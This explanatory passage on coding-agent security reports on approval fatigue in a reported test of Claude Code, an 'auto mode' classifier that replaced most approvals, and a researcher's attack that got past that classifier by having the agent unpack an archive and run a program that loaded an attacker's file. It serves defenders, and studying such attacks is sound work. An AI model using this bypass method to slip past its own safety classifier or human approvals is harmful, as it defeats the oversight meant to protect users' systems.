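An approval step has probably failed if users accept nearly every request within a second or two. Willison reports that in a test Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers used the coding tool Claude Code. Partway through each session, they were asked to approve a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had warned a year earlier that tired or overloaded people would approve unsafe actions. A company can run a similar test on its own staff with a command that looks dangerous but does nothing. If few people refuse, the company should ask for approval only for actions that are hard to reverse.

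In response, Anthropic replaced most approvals with "auto mode", in which a classifier decides which commands may run. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same test, and Anthropic made it the default for most plans. Anthropic had also commissioned an outside company to test the versions available in mid-July. None of the company's 720 injection attempts, across 72 scenarios, succeeded against the three Claude models running auto mode.

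Less than three weeks after Anthropic published those results, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. Claude Code unpacked an archive and ran a harmless-looking program, which loaded the attacker's file from the archive in place of a standard one. The model never followed a hidden instruction, so this wasn't strictly prompt injection, and a test limited to hidden instructions could have missed it. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command it used. Rehberger recommends running unattended coding agents in an isolated environment with restricted network access and no passwords or keys.

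Exceptions to a policy are another warning sign. A policy that blocks half of users' tasks puts pressure on the team to switch it off or mark more sources as trusted, and each exception may look reasonable when somebody adds it. The team can count the exceptions every month and run the regression tests with all of them in place, since testing only the original rules would not test the product customers use.
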